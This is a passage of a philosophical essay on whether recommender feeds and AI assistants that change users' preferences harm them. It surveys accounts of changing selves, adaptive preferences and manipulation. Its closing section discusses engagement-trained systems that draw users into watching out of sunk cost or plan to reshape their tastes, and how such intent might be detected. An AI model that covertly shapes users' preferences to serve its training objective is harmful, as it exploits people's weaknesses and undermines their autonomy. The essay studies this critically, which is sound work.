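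Fabian and Dold (2022), in *Agentic preferences*, raise the more basic objection that relying on approval after the fact licenses manipulation. They discuss a proposal to give cafeteria customers smaller plates because big plates create an illusion that makes people take too much food. Customers were apparently just as satisfied afterwards. But plate size also signals how much it is normal to eat, so small plates may introduce a bias where there was none. Nobody had established what the customers wanted beforehand or that they were making a mistake. Their satisfaction would then not justify the change, because they could be just as satisfied wherever the designer chose to steer them.

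Pettigrew agrees that such steering is wrong but doubts that a lack of autonomy explains why. On one popular view, people are autonomous if they endorse their aims after reflecting on them and on how they acquired them, and a person whom the government nudged into parenthood may do so. Pettigrew objects to the power involved. He thinks governments shouldn't shape their citizens' aims, and he suggests that the same may apply to any actor with very significant power over someone's life. The largest platforms plausibly have such power. This is a reason to restrain them, but it doesn't establish whether a particular user is worse off.

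### Being glad afterwards

Elizabeth Harman's example of the grateful prisoner suggested that approval doesn't rule out harm. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Harman (2009) asks when a person may choose something because she expects to be glad she did. This often seems sensible, as when Harman stays in to work on a paper instead of seeing a film because she knows she'll be glad tomorrow.

She then imagines parents whose baby, Stevie, is deaf. A cochlear implant would let him hear and learn to speak. Without it, he would very likely grow up to be a happy deaf adult, with friendships, interests and strengths shaped by his deafness. He would be glad that his parents had left him deaf, and they would be glad too, because they would love the person he had become. By the same reasoning Harman used when she stayed at her desk, they should refuse the implant. She thinks this conclusion is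 wrong, even though the family's later gladness would be reasonable.

She argues that the reasoning depends on a false principle, namely that if you reasonably expect that you will later reasonably prefer something, and that you won't then be less well informed or a worse judge, you should prefer it now. Something similar may hold for beliefs, because beliefs aim at the truth and the truth doesn't change. But what it is reasonable to prefer changes as we come to love particular people. When Stevie is 20, his parents will have a reason to be glad of his deafness, because they will love him as he is. They don't have that reason while he is a baby, because he doesn't yet have the character they will love.

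Harman assumes that being deaf is considerably worse than being able to hear. She admits that this is controversial, and many deaf people reject it. But her case against the principle depends only on the claim that the parents are not required to prefer leaving their child deaf. Someone who thinks a deaf life is no worse can still accept that the child's future happiness doesn't oblige the parents to refuse the implant.

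Comparing how glad a person would be of each outcome, as Parfit does with his two evenings, doesn't help show which is better for them. Harman describes Mary, who has four children and is only just coping. A fifth would leave the whole family considerably worse off. If Mary has the child, she will love it and find the thought of its not existing unbearable. If she doesn't, she will be mildly pleased with her prudence. She would be far more glad of having the child, though it is the worse choice, because her love would be more intense than her satisfaction at having been prudent.

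Harman still treats expected gladness as evidence in ordinary cases, since people are usually glad of a choice because it made things better. It isn't good evidence if the gladness would be unreasonable, rest on misleading information, or come from attachment to someone or an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have been. This last exception may well apply to the woman with the feed. If she is glad because it led her to a choir she would always have enjoyed, her gladness is evidence that the feed was good for her. It is much weaker evidence if she is glad only because she can no longer imagine wanting to spend an evening with a novel.

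The reader's earlier preference is open to a similar doubt, though. She would have hated the prospect of scrolling partly because she was attached to books, and that attachment doesn't prove that books were better for her. Harman's argument also has limited force against the original puzzle. Harman treats later satisfaction only as a sign that a choice was right, but she notes that a desire theorist would treat it as part of what makes the choice right. Someone who accepts premise 2 can therefore agree that approval is poor evidence of anything else and still hold that welfare consists in a satisfied life.

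### Weighing the selves

In his own proposal, Pettigrew regards a person choosing now as acting on behalf of all her past, present and future selves, much as a government acts on behalf of citizens who disagree. Each self has local utilities, which are numbers for how much it values each whole life. A life's global utility is a weighted average of the local utilities that the selves who exist in that life assign to it. Pettigrew proposes that global utility should guide the choice.

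In his main example, someone rates a child-free life 12 and parenthood 8, but as a parent would rate parenthood 128. If they give their present self three times the weight of their future self, parenthood gets ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38. The child-free life gets 12 whatever the weights, because they would go on rating it 12. So they should adopt a child, although they don't now want to. The method also counts against the feed that left its user jaded. With the same weights, life with the feed scores ¾ × 9 + ¼ × 3 = 7.5, less than the 8 the user would have kept without it.

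We can simplify the woman's life to two selves, a reader and a scroller. The reading life scores 8 whatever the weights, since only the reader lives it. The scrolling life contains both selves and scores between 3 and 8, depending on how much weight the reader gets. So on the original ratings, the scrolling life never scores higher under Pettigrew's method, and it ties only if the reader gets no weight. For the weights to reverse this result under his method, the scroller would have to like her life more than the reader liked hers, for example by rating it 10. Alternatively, we could depart from Pettigrew and let both selves judge both lives.

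| Who judges | Reader's weight | Scroller's weight | Life with the feed | Life without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the selves in each life, original ratings | ¾ | ¼ | 4.25 | 8 |
| | ¼ | ¾ | 6.75 | 8 |
| Only the selves in each life, scroller rates scrolling 10 | ¾ | ¼ | 4.75 | 8 |
| | ¼ | ¾ | 8.25 | 8 |
| Both selves judge both lives, original ratings | ¾ | ¼ | 4.25 | 6.75 |
| | ¼ | ¾ | 6.75 | 4.25 |

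In the last two pairs of rows, the result matches the preferences of whichever self has more weight. The method's results are therefore only as well justified as our choice of weights.

Pettigrew thinks people must give each of their selves some weight, unless that self's values are morally abhorrent. A past self who made sacrifices may deserve more. If the woman once worked weekends to pay for the free evenings she now spends scrolling, she should perhaps give more weight to what she wanted them for. Future selves may also deserve more weight when a decision affects them disproportionately. Beyond these obligations, people are free to favour the selves they identify with or to divide the weight equally.

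None of this settles the woman's case. Giving more weight to the self she identifies with favours the reader before she installs the feed and the scroller afterwards. Equal weights look more neutral, but if each year of life counts as one self, the answer depends on her age when she installs the feed. If she lives to 80 and we treat her, for simplicity, as a reader from birth until then, the reader gets three quarters of the weight when she installs it at 60 and one quarter when she installs it at 20. With a later rating of 10, the same feed would be bad for the older user and good for the younger one. Oddly, companies could then justify changing people's preferences by doing it early in their lives. Pettigrew's considerations also leave out how the later self came about, which seemed to be the difference between the feed and the English teacher.

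Strong feelings can also outweigh a low weighting. Even if the prospective parent gave his present self nine tenths of the weight, parenthood would score 20 against 12, because his later self values it at 128. A system that made its users wildly enthusiastic could pass in the same way, unless the scale has a ceiling, as the woman's does. Pettigrew also needs to compare the numbers that different selves assign, and it is unclear what would put a later self's 128 and an earlier self's 12 on the same scale.

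Pettigrew offers this as an account of how to choose and of when a nudge is legitimate. His test for nudges takes more than a single sum, because a nudge must come out ahead on the person's global utilities both before and after it. If the woman always gave her current self three quarters of the weight and came to rate scrolling 10, the feed would score 4.75 beforehand and 8.25 afterwards, against 8 for the alternative both times, so it would fail. Many people have never settled how much their future selves should count, and for them Pettigrew requires strong evidence of how they would settle it. A platform has plenty of data about people who resemble the woman, but if most of them already use the feed, the data would mainly reflect the weights of people it has changed.

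### Letting each life judge itself

Krister Bykvist rejects this kind of compromise in *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006). He considers someone who will wish she were single if she marries and wish she were married if she stays single. In his view, how good a life is for you doesn't depend on what you would think of it while living a different one, so we should compare how strongly she would favour married life while married with how strongly she would favour single life while single.

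Bykvist's 2007 paper argues for this by showing that two attractive principles conflict. One is that a life is good for you if you would favour it while leading it. The other is that one life is better for you than another if you would prefer it whichever of the two you led. Suppose that if you stayed single, you would rate single life at 0, which is neutral, and marriage at −2. If you married, you would rate marriage at 6 and single life at 8. You would then prefer single life either way, even though you would favour your life if you married and be indifferent to it if you stayed single. Bykvist keeps the first principle and drops the second, so he concludes that marriage is better for you.

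In the woman's case, Bykvist's rule compares the reader's 8 for reading with the scroller's 8 for scrolling, which is the last row of the table that introduced the puzzle. He gives perhaps the best argument for this comparison. If you would love a life throughout and have no regrets, it is hard to see why the distaste of someone you never became should count against that life.

But the woman was once the reader, and she held her old ratings for years in the same life that now contains the feed. In his 2007 argument, Bykvist assumes that a person's attitudes stay the same throughout any one life. He says the argument doesn't deal with conflicts across time or with newly created desires, and the feed produced both.

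Bykvist has since extended the view to changes over time, so that only the attitudes a person has during a period determine how well off she is in it. Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, objects that if a young person cares how she will live when she is old, it is arbitrary to leave that attitude out. If we divide the woman's life into two equal periods, before and after the change, Bykvist's rule gives 8 + 8 = 16 with or without the feed. On Moreno's approach, each self's attitude to each period counts towards the lifetime total. With the feed, the reader contributes 8 for the first period and 3 for the second, and the scroller contributes 3 and 8, which makes 22. Without it, all four numbers are 8 and the total is 32. The feed therefore lowers her total by 10, although she was content in both periods. The same calculation would also count against the English teacher, so it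 probably treats too many changes in preference as harmful.

Moreno's explanation of why Bykvist's rule seems so plausible is more helpful. Someone who loves grapes now, and knows he'll dislike them when he is old, probably doesn't care whether his older self has any. His liking for grapes concerns what he would enjoy today. But Bykvist himself gives an example of a wish that doesn't depend on his continuing to have it. He wants to be honest and healthy in the future, even if by then he has become dishonest and lazy and no longer wants to be either.

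So we need to know what the woman's old score of 3 for scrolling meant. If she wanted to read novels only as long as she enjoyed them, her preference lapsed when her taste changed, and the feed didn't frustrate it. If she wanted to be a reader for the rest of her life, whatever she might come to enjoy, the feed went against something she cared about. This distinction seems a better basis for counting earlier preferences than giving them a fixed weight. It would protect commitments such as a faith, a vocation or a marriage, but not most past tastes in entertainment.

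This answer is incomplete, because people also outgrow commitments. A girl who swears at 15 that she will never settle in her home town, but lives there happily at 40, doesn't seem worse off for breaking her vow. We might say that she had good reasons to change her mind and that a user whose feed wore down a commitment did not. But then our judgment depends much more on the reasons for the change than on her satisfaction at either age.

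### What a designer can still claim

Most recommender research doesn't discuss any of this. Khosrowi and Beck argue that the field has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related, and so no explicit theory of which preferences matter for welfare. In their view, researchers instead appeal vaguely to old economic theories that decades of work in behavioural science and philosophy have contradicted. They also question whether recommender systems have any real information about the preferences that matter for welfare. They are criticising how people justify these systems, and their criticism could hold even if many users are better off with them.

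Even research that looks beyond engagement can take its measure of welfare for granted. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) simulates 250 people travelling in a city, trains a recommender on 59 days of their feedback and tests it on the sixtieth. It compares ordinary recommendation with versions that screen out suggestions likely to leave a person worse off or regretful. The benchmark is an "oracle" with access to each person's true preferences, such as how they value time and leisure, and it sets the upper limit on achievable welfare. This is reasonable for simulated people whose preferences don't change. If the recommender could also change them, the old and new preferences would each have their own upper limit, and whoever wrote the training objective would have to choose between them.

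If Khosrowi and Beck are right, a system's accurate predictions of what people will watch don't show that it is good for them. A designer can still make more modest claims. A system that finds the Portuguese lessons a user was looking for, or holds her to a bedtime she set herself, has helped her do something she already wanted to do. These are Sunstein's first two kinds of case. A designer can also look for things that both selves want. The reader and the scroller may both want enough sleep and accurate news, even if they disagree about novels.

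Fabian and Dold think designers can use nudges to serve what they call agentic preferences, which are stable, reasonable and autonomous, and contribute to a person's well-being. People form these by trying out an idea of who they want to be and noticing how it feels. In their example, someone who hopes to become an astronaut keeps skipping the gym but loves her course in astrochemistry. If missing the gym doesn't upset her, a career in research may suit her better. Fabian and Dold say the theory offers little insight into why someone prefers one brand of butter, and much of what a feed ranks is more like a choice of butter than a choice of career. It is also hard to justify a system by appealing to agentic preferences that it helps form. If a feed supplies most of what the woman tries in the evenings, she may settle by trial and error on the best of what it showed her.

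The most direct way to serve the earlier self is to ask her what she values before her preferences change. A platform could let users name the interests and commitments they would mind losing, then check whether its recommendations were weakening those attachments. It would not have to decide that novels are better than clips, or that people who change are mistaken. The woman might have named reading if asked, but many users would have no answer ready, and for them the designer would still have to choose which self to serve.

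## Adaptive preferences: when satisfaction is weak evidence of welfare

If a user can't say what she would mind losing, a designer may fall back on whether she seems satisfied now. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster gave the best-known reason to distrust that measure. In the fable, a fox can't reach some grapes, so he declares them sour and loses interest. Elster calls a preference adaptive when it has adjusted in this way to what is available.

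Elster criticized the kind of utilitarianism that measures welfare by satisfied wants. By that measure, keeping the fox from the grapes doesn't reduce his welfare, because he thinks they're sour anyway. But as Elster points out in the book's title chapter, *Sour grapes*, the fox thinks they're sour only because he is convinced that he can't have them, so his preferences are a poor justification for keeping the grapes from him.

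Richard Holton, in a preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's book, separates two complaints about adaptive preferences. The first is that the fox would have been better off with the grapes, however well he copes without them. Someone who believes that welfare is just satisfied preference can deny this. They will find it harder to answer the second, which is that if people's preferences adapted to anything, every policy would satisfy them, and the goal of satisfying preferences couldn't help us choose between policies. A platform would be in this position if its users came to like whatever it showed them. Real users don't adapt that completely, but to the extent that they do adapt, satisfaction scores can't show which feed to build.

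### Behind the fox's back

Elster doesn't object to all adjustment of preferences to circumstances. A Stoic or a Buddhist may deliberately train himself to want only what he can have, which Elster calls character planning. In the fable of the sour grapes, a drive changes what the fox wants "behind his back", without any such plan. Elster adds that sour grapes tends to change preferences more than the circumstances require. It also usually involves disparaging what is out of reach, while a planner learns to value what is within reach.

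We can test this distinction and the accounts that followed it on three users, all of whom are content. Ines used to go to small concerts. Her feed lists events in her city but leaves out small concerts because few people click on them. She concluded that there weren't any left, and a year later she says live music was never worth the trouble. Tom's video feed offers everything from opera to welding, and he can search for any of it. But he once lingered on some clips of people restoring old tools, and after a year of similar clips he has little taste for anything else. Ruth's friends have moved away or had children, and arranging to see one takes two weeks of messages. She now prefers talking to an assistant and says that friends were always hard work.

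Ines resembles the fox if she stopped liking concerts because she believed there were none. If she had never heard of them, she would be missing something, but her preferences would not have adapted. Ruth's preference looks like sour grapes if she began to find friends hard work after the third cancelled dinner, but she was planning if she saw that her friends would be busy for years and decided to make the most of the assistant. Tom's preference isn't adaptive on Elster's account, because nothing he wanted became unavailable.

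Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, finds three ways of distinguishing the fox from the planner in Elster's writing and argues that none of them works. The first is that the fox's change of preference had a cause, but so did the planner's. The second is that the fox was unaware of the process, but hardly anyone cultivates hunger or sleepiness on purpose, and these are harmless. The third and most promising is that a drive shapes the fox's preferences while a meta-preference shapes the planner's. But limited options can also produce meta-preferences. Colburn borrows Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife who doesn't want to wash the dishes but wishes she had no such disobedient preferences. She may wish this only because her society offers so little to independent-minded women. If she then brought herself to like washing up, Elster would have to call it character planning.

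Colburn's repair is to ask whether a preference depends on the person not knowing what explains it. The fox can't think "I find the grapes sour because I can't reach them" and go on finding them sour for that reason. Colburn calls this covert influence and thinks it undermines autonomy, meaning deciding for oneself what is valuable and living accordingly. Tom's taste seems to pass this test. He can know that he likes the clips because he has seen hundreds of them and still like them, much as someone can know that she likes strong tea because her parents drank it. But Ines might not keep her low opinion of live music if she saw a full list of concerts.

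Showing her the list wouldn't settle the matter, though. She might read it and still stay at home because she has come to enjoy quiet evenings. Her preference would then have a new explanation, but the original one could still have been covert.

### Deprivation and flourishing

The economist Amartya Sen used the same idea to criticise measures of welfare based on happiness or satisfied desire. People who live with hardship for years often learn to want little and to take pleasure in small things, so their contentment can conceal how badly off they are. Sen's best-known evidence is a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Widows were a particularly deprived group, yet only 2 or 3 percent of them described their health as ill or indifferent, compared with nearly half of widowers. Sen proposed looking instead at people's capabilities, meaning what they are able to do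 and be.

A hypothetical example shows how much adaptation can weaken the evidence. Suppose half of all people have lives that are going well, and 90% of them say they are satisfied, compared with 30% of everyone else. Someone who says she is satisfied then has a 75% chance of living well. If adaptation raises the 30% to 80%, her chance falls to 53%, barely above the 50% we would assume without asking her.

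In this argument, as in Harman's about being glad afterwards, satisfaction is only a sign of welfare. A desire theorist would reject that assumption. Sen's example is convincing because a doctor could examine the widows and find that they were ill, but no similar examination could show whether tool restoration is bad for Tom.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum holds that "some existing preferences are actually bad bases for social policy", and defends a list of central capabilities that governments should secure for everyone. Many men have preferred to deny women some of these capabilities, and many women have not wanted them for themselves. People may decline to use the capabilities, as someone with plenty of food may choose to fast. The list includes being able to form attachments to other people, so Ruth's lack of access to friends would matter however satisfied she was. Ines and Tom have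 lost less of what Nussbaum would consider central.

In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, Serene Khader counts a preference as adaptive if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, it formed in conditions that are bad for flourishing, and the person might be persuaded to change it by examining it and experiencing better conditions. Such a preference can be conscious and perfectly rational.

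In *Adaptive preferences*, Khader gives a practical reason for not defining adaptive preferences as failures of autonomy. That definition is especially likely to encourage people to discount what the deprived say about their own lives. A reviewer of Khader's book objects that this draws a conclusion about what these preferences are from a premise about what it is good to tell people. It might be disrespectful to tell a woman that her choice isn't really her own, but it might still be true. The objection is fair, but it doesn't damage Khader's positive account, because a preference can be bad for someone whether or not it is autonomous.

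Khader's account nearly reverses Elster's conclusions about the three users. Nobody needs small concerts for basic flourishing, so Ines's preference, the one most like the fox's, isn't adaptive in Khader's sense. Neither is Tom's, unless the clips crowd out sleep, work or other people. Ruth's may well be. If the assistant leaves her without close relationships, and she would go back to her friends if they lived nearby, her preference plausibly meets all three conditions even if she knowingly planned it.

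The book also describes mistakes that well-meaning outsiders make, and all of them are possible with Ruth. Outsiders may take a choice among poor options for a settled preference. Ruth's behaviour shows that she prefers the assistant to an evening alone or a fortnight of messages, but not whether she would prefer it to a friend next door. They may also overlook a forced trade-off. Khader's example is a woman who risks HIV to avoid angering her husband, because she depends on him for income and physical security. Ruth may be giving up company so that she can sleep before early shifts. Or they may mistake an unfamiliar way of flourishing for deprivation. Ruth may be a solitary person who has finally found the amount of conversation she likes.

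### In defence of adapting

Donald Bruckner thinks that philosophers have condemned too many adaptive preferences. Most people's ambitions respond to what they can realistically do. If a 19-year-old who isn't quite good enough to play professional football loses interest in it and comes to love physiotherapy, it would be strange to tell her that her satisfaction doesn't count. Bruckner assumes that people's preferences ordinarily give them some reason to act, and he sees no general ground for excluding adaptive ones. On his view, whether a preference is worth pursuing depends on the person's own appraisal of it. La Fontaine ends his version of the fable, which Elster prints at the head of his chapter, by asking whether the fox didn't do better than to complain, and Bruckner's view explains why that is a fair question.

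Tom and Ruth both pass this test if they stand by their preferences on reflection. Ines may pass too, which is less comfortable, since she would be reflecting without knowing what is on. Bruckner thinks requiring people to know all the relevant facts is too demanding, so the test needs an intermediate standard, which is hard to specify. Friedman's example raises the further problem that the conditions that produced a preference may also have produced the person's approval of it. But if we distrusted everyone's approval for this reason, we would have to distrust the physiotherapist's too.

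Dale Dorsey goes further and calls adaptive preferences a red herring, arguing that the fact that a preference is adaptive has no significance of its own and that focusing on it distracts from whatever is really wrong. The three users' cases largely support this. If isolation is bad for Ruth, it is presumably also bad for a man who has always preferred machines to people, though his friends live on his street, since it is hard to see why the history of her preference should make the difference. Ines has reason to complain that her feed left out the concerts, but she would have had the same complaint, and been unhappier, if she had kept loving live music. With Tom, we want to know what else he might be doing and whether the clips fit with what he cares about, and we can't learn either from how he acquired the taste.

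This seems right about what makes a life go badly, but adaptation can still make contentment weaker evidence of welfare. Ruth would probably say she was content even if her options had shrunk further, so her contentment is weak evidence that they are good enough. The man on the street of friends had a real choice, so his contentment is stronger evidence.

Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, argues that the same adaptive preference can be bad for its holder when judged from one point in time and unobjectionable when judged from another. The argument relies on transformative experiences, which change what a person values. Once such an experience has given someone an adaptive preference, satisfying it may be better for her than the alternative would now be. Judged from before the experience, though, a different transformation might have been better for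 her. Terlazzo argues that both claims hold on the most widely defended theories of well-being, so they don't depend on equating welfare with satisfied preferences.

Suppose that when her friends moved away, Ruth could have joined a walking group and, over a year or two, become someone who enjoys her neighbours' company. At that point, the group was the better prospect. But she took up the assistant, and now an evening with strangers exhausts her, so talking to the assistant may be better for her. On Terlazzo's view, we can make both claims without weighting her earlier and later selves, which leaves open whether she was harmed overall. The view still gives a company or regulator one reason to act before people adapt, and another not to withdraw the product abruptly afterwards. Much the same could be true of Tom. Ines has probably changed less, and one good concert might bring her back.

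| Account | Ines (hidden concerts) | Tom (one acquired taste) | Ruth (assistant over friends) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elster | Adaptive | Not adaptive | Adaptive unless she planned it |
| Khader | Too minor to count | Too minor, unless it crowds out basic needs | Probably adaptive |
| Bruckner | Fine if she endorses it | Fine if he endorses it | Fine if she endorses it |
| Dorsey | The missing listings are the problem | His history doesn't settle it | Isolation is the problem, if anything is |
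| Terlazzo | Probably little lasting change | Perhaps a poor prospect before, fine now | Perhaps a poor prospect before, fine now |

Much of the disagreement between Elster and Khader arises because they use "adaptive preference" to mean different things. Elster wanted to know whether a preference could justify the arrangement that produced it, and Ines's preference can't. Khader wants to identify people whose lives need improving, and Ruth is more likely than Ines to be one of them.

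### When a feed adds options

Neither of them gives much reason to object to Tom's feed. Adaptive preferences are usually diagnosed in people who lack options, and Tom has more options than he has ever had. The woman who gave up novels didn't lack options either, since she still had her books and the feed gave her something else to do. The idea of adaptive preference therefore doesn't straightforwardly cover the case this puzzle began with.

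We could bring it back by looking at what users see. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) describes how a typical social media feed narrows a pool of perhaps millions of items to about 500 that might interest the user, then ranks them. Tom can search for the rest, but only if he thinks to. So his feed also hides things, and it differs less from Ines's than it first appeared to. But a library also leaves most of its books out of sight, and we don't say it restricts its readers. How easily Tom could find something else if he wanted to seems to matter more than how much he sees.

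Options can also shrink because of what other people do. If most of the readers in a town switch to video feeds, its book club closes, and anyone who wants to return to reading can no longer join it. Ruth's friends may be harder to reach partly because they have assistants of their own. Each person gains an option, but their combined choices remove another one. We would miss that loss if we counted the options a product adds for one user at a time.

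Brown worries instead that feeds like Tom's learn mostly from behaviour, which is weak evidence of people's meta-preferences. Tom's viewing history can't show whether he is happy to be someone who spends his evenings on tool restoration. But Brown also thinks that recommendations can help people understand themselves, as a friend's advice can. Tom may have discovered that he would love to work with his hands, and he is more likely to be right if he can find out why the feed picked those clips. If it picked them because men of his age tend to watch them, he can learn less about himself from them than he might suppose. Brown therefore favours feeds that users can control and that explain their choices, which would help Tom without anyone having to decide whether his taste is good.

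### Who may discount a satisfied user's preference?

Calling Ruth's preference adaptive suggests that an outsider knows better than she does what is good for her. This is uncomfortable for philosophers and regulators to say about feeds and assistants, because many of them prefer books and dinner parties and may be mistaking a difference in taste for a deprivation. Terlazzo objects to perfectionist accounts such as Nussbaum's, which judge preferences by a standard of the good life. Terlazzo argues that Nussbaum's account shows people one kind of respect but not another, and that an acceptable account must show both.

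We can say that Ruth's contentment is weak evidence of her welfare and still let her keep using her assistant, so the charge of paternalism is weaker than it looks. We can also change her circumstances instead of her preferences. According to *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, when someone chooses rationally in bad conditions, intervention should aim only at the conditions. For Ruth that might mean later buses or a café that stays open in the evening. If she could see her friends easily and still preferred the assistant, the case for calling her deprived would be much weaker. The book's reviewer asks why we should call such preferences adaptive at all, rather than simply describing them as choices made under bad conditions, and for Ruth the plainer description seems enough.

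Some preferences may still need questioning. Khader wants outsiders to work out the aims and means of any intervention with the person concerned, and assumes that people generally want to flourish. Khader admits that people who really don't want to flourish are difficult cases for the theory. An assistant could discuss Ruth's life with her at length, but it is badly placed to judge whether she should keep talking if the company that runs it earns more when she does.

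*Constructive Alignment* (2026) defends deliberate shaping in some cases. It cites a tradition going back to Aristotle on which education should form people's desires, and bioethicists who distinguish autonomous preferences from those formed under coercion or illness. It adds that systems which structure interaction are never neutral. If so, a platform can't avoid influencing Tom by declining to judge his taste, but that doesn't entitle it to correct his taste. Schools shape pupils' desires too, but parents and the public can see what they teach and object to it. The lack of neutrality seems a better argument for letting users and the public see and object to what platforms do than for letting platforms act as teachers.

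### Judging options instead of satisfaction

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) argues that AI strengthens the case for looking beyond satisfaction. Choices are better evidence of welfare when people's preferences form independently of whatever serves them. AI systems can recommend and persuade while they respond to what people want, so a system can become very good at satisfying wants it helped create. In the fable, the vine stays the same whatever the fox thinks of it, but Tom's feed changes in response to him and then changes him in turn, so his satisfaction is even less of an independent check on it.

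Ruan would ask instead whether users have meaningful options, understand the relevant consequences, can refuse or leave, can revise their ends, and have some say in governing the system. An AI agent might pursue the goal a person gave it while gradually making her less able to change that goal, and we couldn't tell this from her satisfaction. On this approach, Tom's interest in tool restoration needn't be a problem, but we should ask whether he could still take an interest in something else, a question Elster and Khader mostly don't raise. His platform could test this by offering him a wider mix for a month. Ines's feed does badly on meaningful options. Ruth's assistant may do well if it doesn't discourage her from calling her friends.

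Ruan denies that the theory imposes one plan of life. That denial is more convincing for the ability to leave and to change one's mind than for the rest of the theory, which counts spiritual and planetary well-being as parts of flourishing. Even the test of options requires someone to decide which options are meaningful, because ten million more clips wouldn't make up for Ines losing every concert hall. But that is a smaller decision than how she should spend her evenings, and she can take part in it.

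The ability to revise one's ends is also a doubtful measure of welfare. A contented monk may be unable to imagine giving up his faith, but few people would conclude that his life is going badly. We would think differently if his monastery had worked to make leaving unthinkable. So Ruan's criterion seems more plausible as a limit on what a system may do to Tom than as a measure of his welfare.

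## Manipulation and consent: wrongs that need no loss of welfare

A company can wrong people without leaving anyone worse off. Suppose a landlord lets himself into a tenant's flat while she is at work, looks round and leaves everything as it was. She never finds out and loses nothing, but he has wronged her. The feed may have done something comparable to the woman who gave up novels, usually called manipulation. If so, she has a complaint even if her life scores 8 either way.

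*Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives two grounds for thinking manipulation wrong. On Kantian grounds, it deprives people of agency and fails to respect their autonomy. On welfarist grounds, it replaces the choices of people who usually know their own situation best with those of outsiders who know less. This explains why manipulation tends to leave people worse off, which supports a general rule against it. But it gives little reason to object in a case where nobody lost anything, so the woman's complaint has to rest mainly on the Kantian ground.

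### Does manipulation have to be hidden?

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how she decides. An influence is covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting her. People are always under some influence, and they can usually allow for it, as a shopper does when she knows that the salesman earns a commission, but they can't allow for an influence that is hidden. By this definition, placing salad at eye level in a cafeteria to get people to choose it is plausibly manipulation, while putting a nutrition label on food is not.

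On this account, manipulation always does some damage, even when it helps people towards their own goals. Susser and colleagues imagine someone who has fought a bad habit all his life and finds one day that it has gone. He would be happy, but he might also be confused and suspicious about what had changed him. They call this damage a harm to the process of deciding, whatever the outcome. A large enough benefit could justify manipulation, for instance if it were the only way to save someone's life.

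This fits the woman's case fairly well. She knew that software chose her videos, but she didn't know that they were changing what she wanted. It is less clear that the feed exploited a weakness, since it may only have shown her things she enjoyed.

Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, argues that manipulation can also be open. In one example, a father who thinks New York is dangerous keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, and she cancels her trip out of guilt. In another, an employee wants the same promotion as a colleague who is a recovering alcoholic. He drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and makes no secret of why. She relapses, and he gets the promotion. Susser and colleagues suspect that in most such cases the manipulator is trying to hide his strategy and failing. That may be true of some guilt trips, but it isn't true of the employee.

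Klenk admits that requiring manipulation to be secret helped the theory distinguish it from coercion. If an influence is open and the target goes along willingly, it is hard to say what is wrong with it, and if she goes along unwillingly, it looks like coercion. He proposes that manipulation is careless influence. If "careless" means not caring whether the target has good reason to do what you want, this is a fairly good description of a feed that ranks videos only by watch time.

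Claire Benn and Seth Lazar also deny that manipulation must be hidden, and Ashton and Franklin (2022) agree in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*. On this view, an influence can manipulate us even if we know about it and understand how it works, because knowing about a weakness doesn't remove it.

The disagreement affects what platforms should do. If manipulation has to be hidden, a company could stop manipulating its users by explaining the feed to them properly. Susser and colleagues think a bare notice would not be enough, because people would also need to understand who was influencing them, how and why. But plenty of people understand that autoplay is there to keep them watching, and they keep watching. It would be odd to say that the manipulation stopped when they read the explanation. Benn and Lazar's view therefore seems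 to better explain the case of the user who is struggling to stop. The satisfied woman isn't struggling, and her complaint, if she has one, is mostly that she didn't know.

Researchers also disagree about whether manipulation always reduces people's autonomy. Susser and colleagues think it does. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to them, argues that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so a loss of autonomy has to be shown separately. If endorsing one's aims is enough for autonomy, the woman is still autonomous.

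*Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* distinguishes being autonomous from having a right to be treated as autonomous, which lets us avoid most of this dispute. A phishing email doesn't reduce the autonomy of an experienced user who spots it at once, but the sender still treated her as someone to exploit. The landlord's wrong is similar. If the platform treated the woman merely as a source of watch time, it wronged her even if she governs her own life as well as before. The seriousness of the wrong presumably depends on what was at stake. It would be minor if she lost some evenings with novels, and grave if an assistant had turned a man against his family.

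### Can a system manipulate without intending to?

Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation requires intention. The sender of the phishing email meant to deceive, but nobody at the video platform wanted the woman to give up books.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) discusses manipulation that designers neither intend nor foresee. In one example, training for engagement leads a system to draw users into long video series. People keep watching because they feel they have already put in so much time, not because they are interested. The system has an incentive to do this, meaning that doing it increases its reward in training. But an incentive isn't enough for manipulation, because the system may never learn to act on it. It isn't strictly necessary either, since a system with random settings could, by chance, do everything a skilled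 manipulator would.

They therefore look for something like intent, which they define without assuming that the system has a mind. A system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. Hal Ashton's more detailed definition requires that the system could have acted otherwise, that it can detect the result, that it predicts its action will cause the result, and that the result is good for it by the measure it was trained on.

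Whether the feed meets these conditions depends on how it works. Suppose it only predicts which video the woman is most likely to watch next. It has alternatives, and it benefits if she comes to love clips, but it doesn't predict her future tastes, so it doesn't intend to change them. Now suppose it plans its recommendations to maximise her viewing over a year, and its internal model predicts that a certain run of videos will make her watch more later. This second feed might show her the same videos as the first, but it could meet all four conditions, at least if it predicts a change in her tastes and not just in her viewing.

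It is difficult in practice to tell whether a system's influence is planned, because the predictions of many modern systems are hidden in their internal workings. Carroll and colleagues suggest one possible test, which is to change how users respond. If the system adapts to keep its influence, that influence looks planned.

Klenk doubts in a footnote that unintentional influence can count as manipulation. But the standard for people may be lower. Carroll and colleagues cite Marcia Baron's view that a person can manipulate others without being aware of intending to, as long as he has an aim and is reckless about how he achieves it. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) similarly considers the designer's intentions, or whether the harm was foreseeable, as in negligence law.

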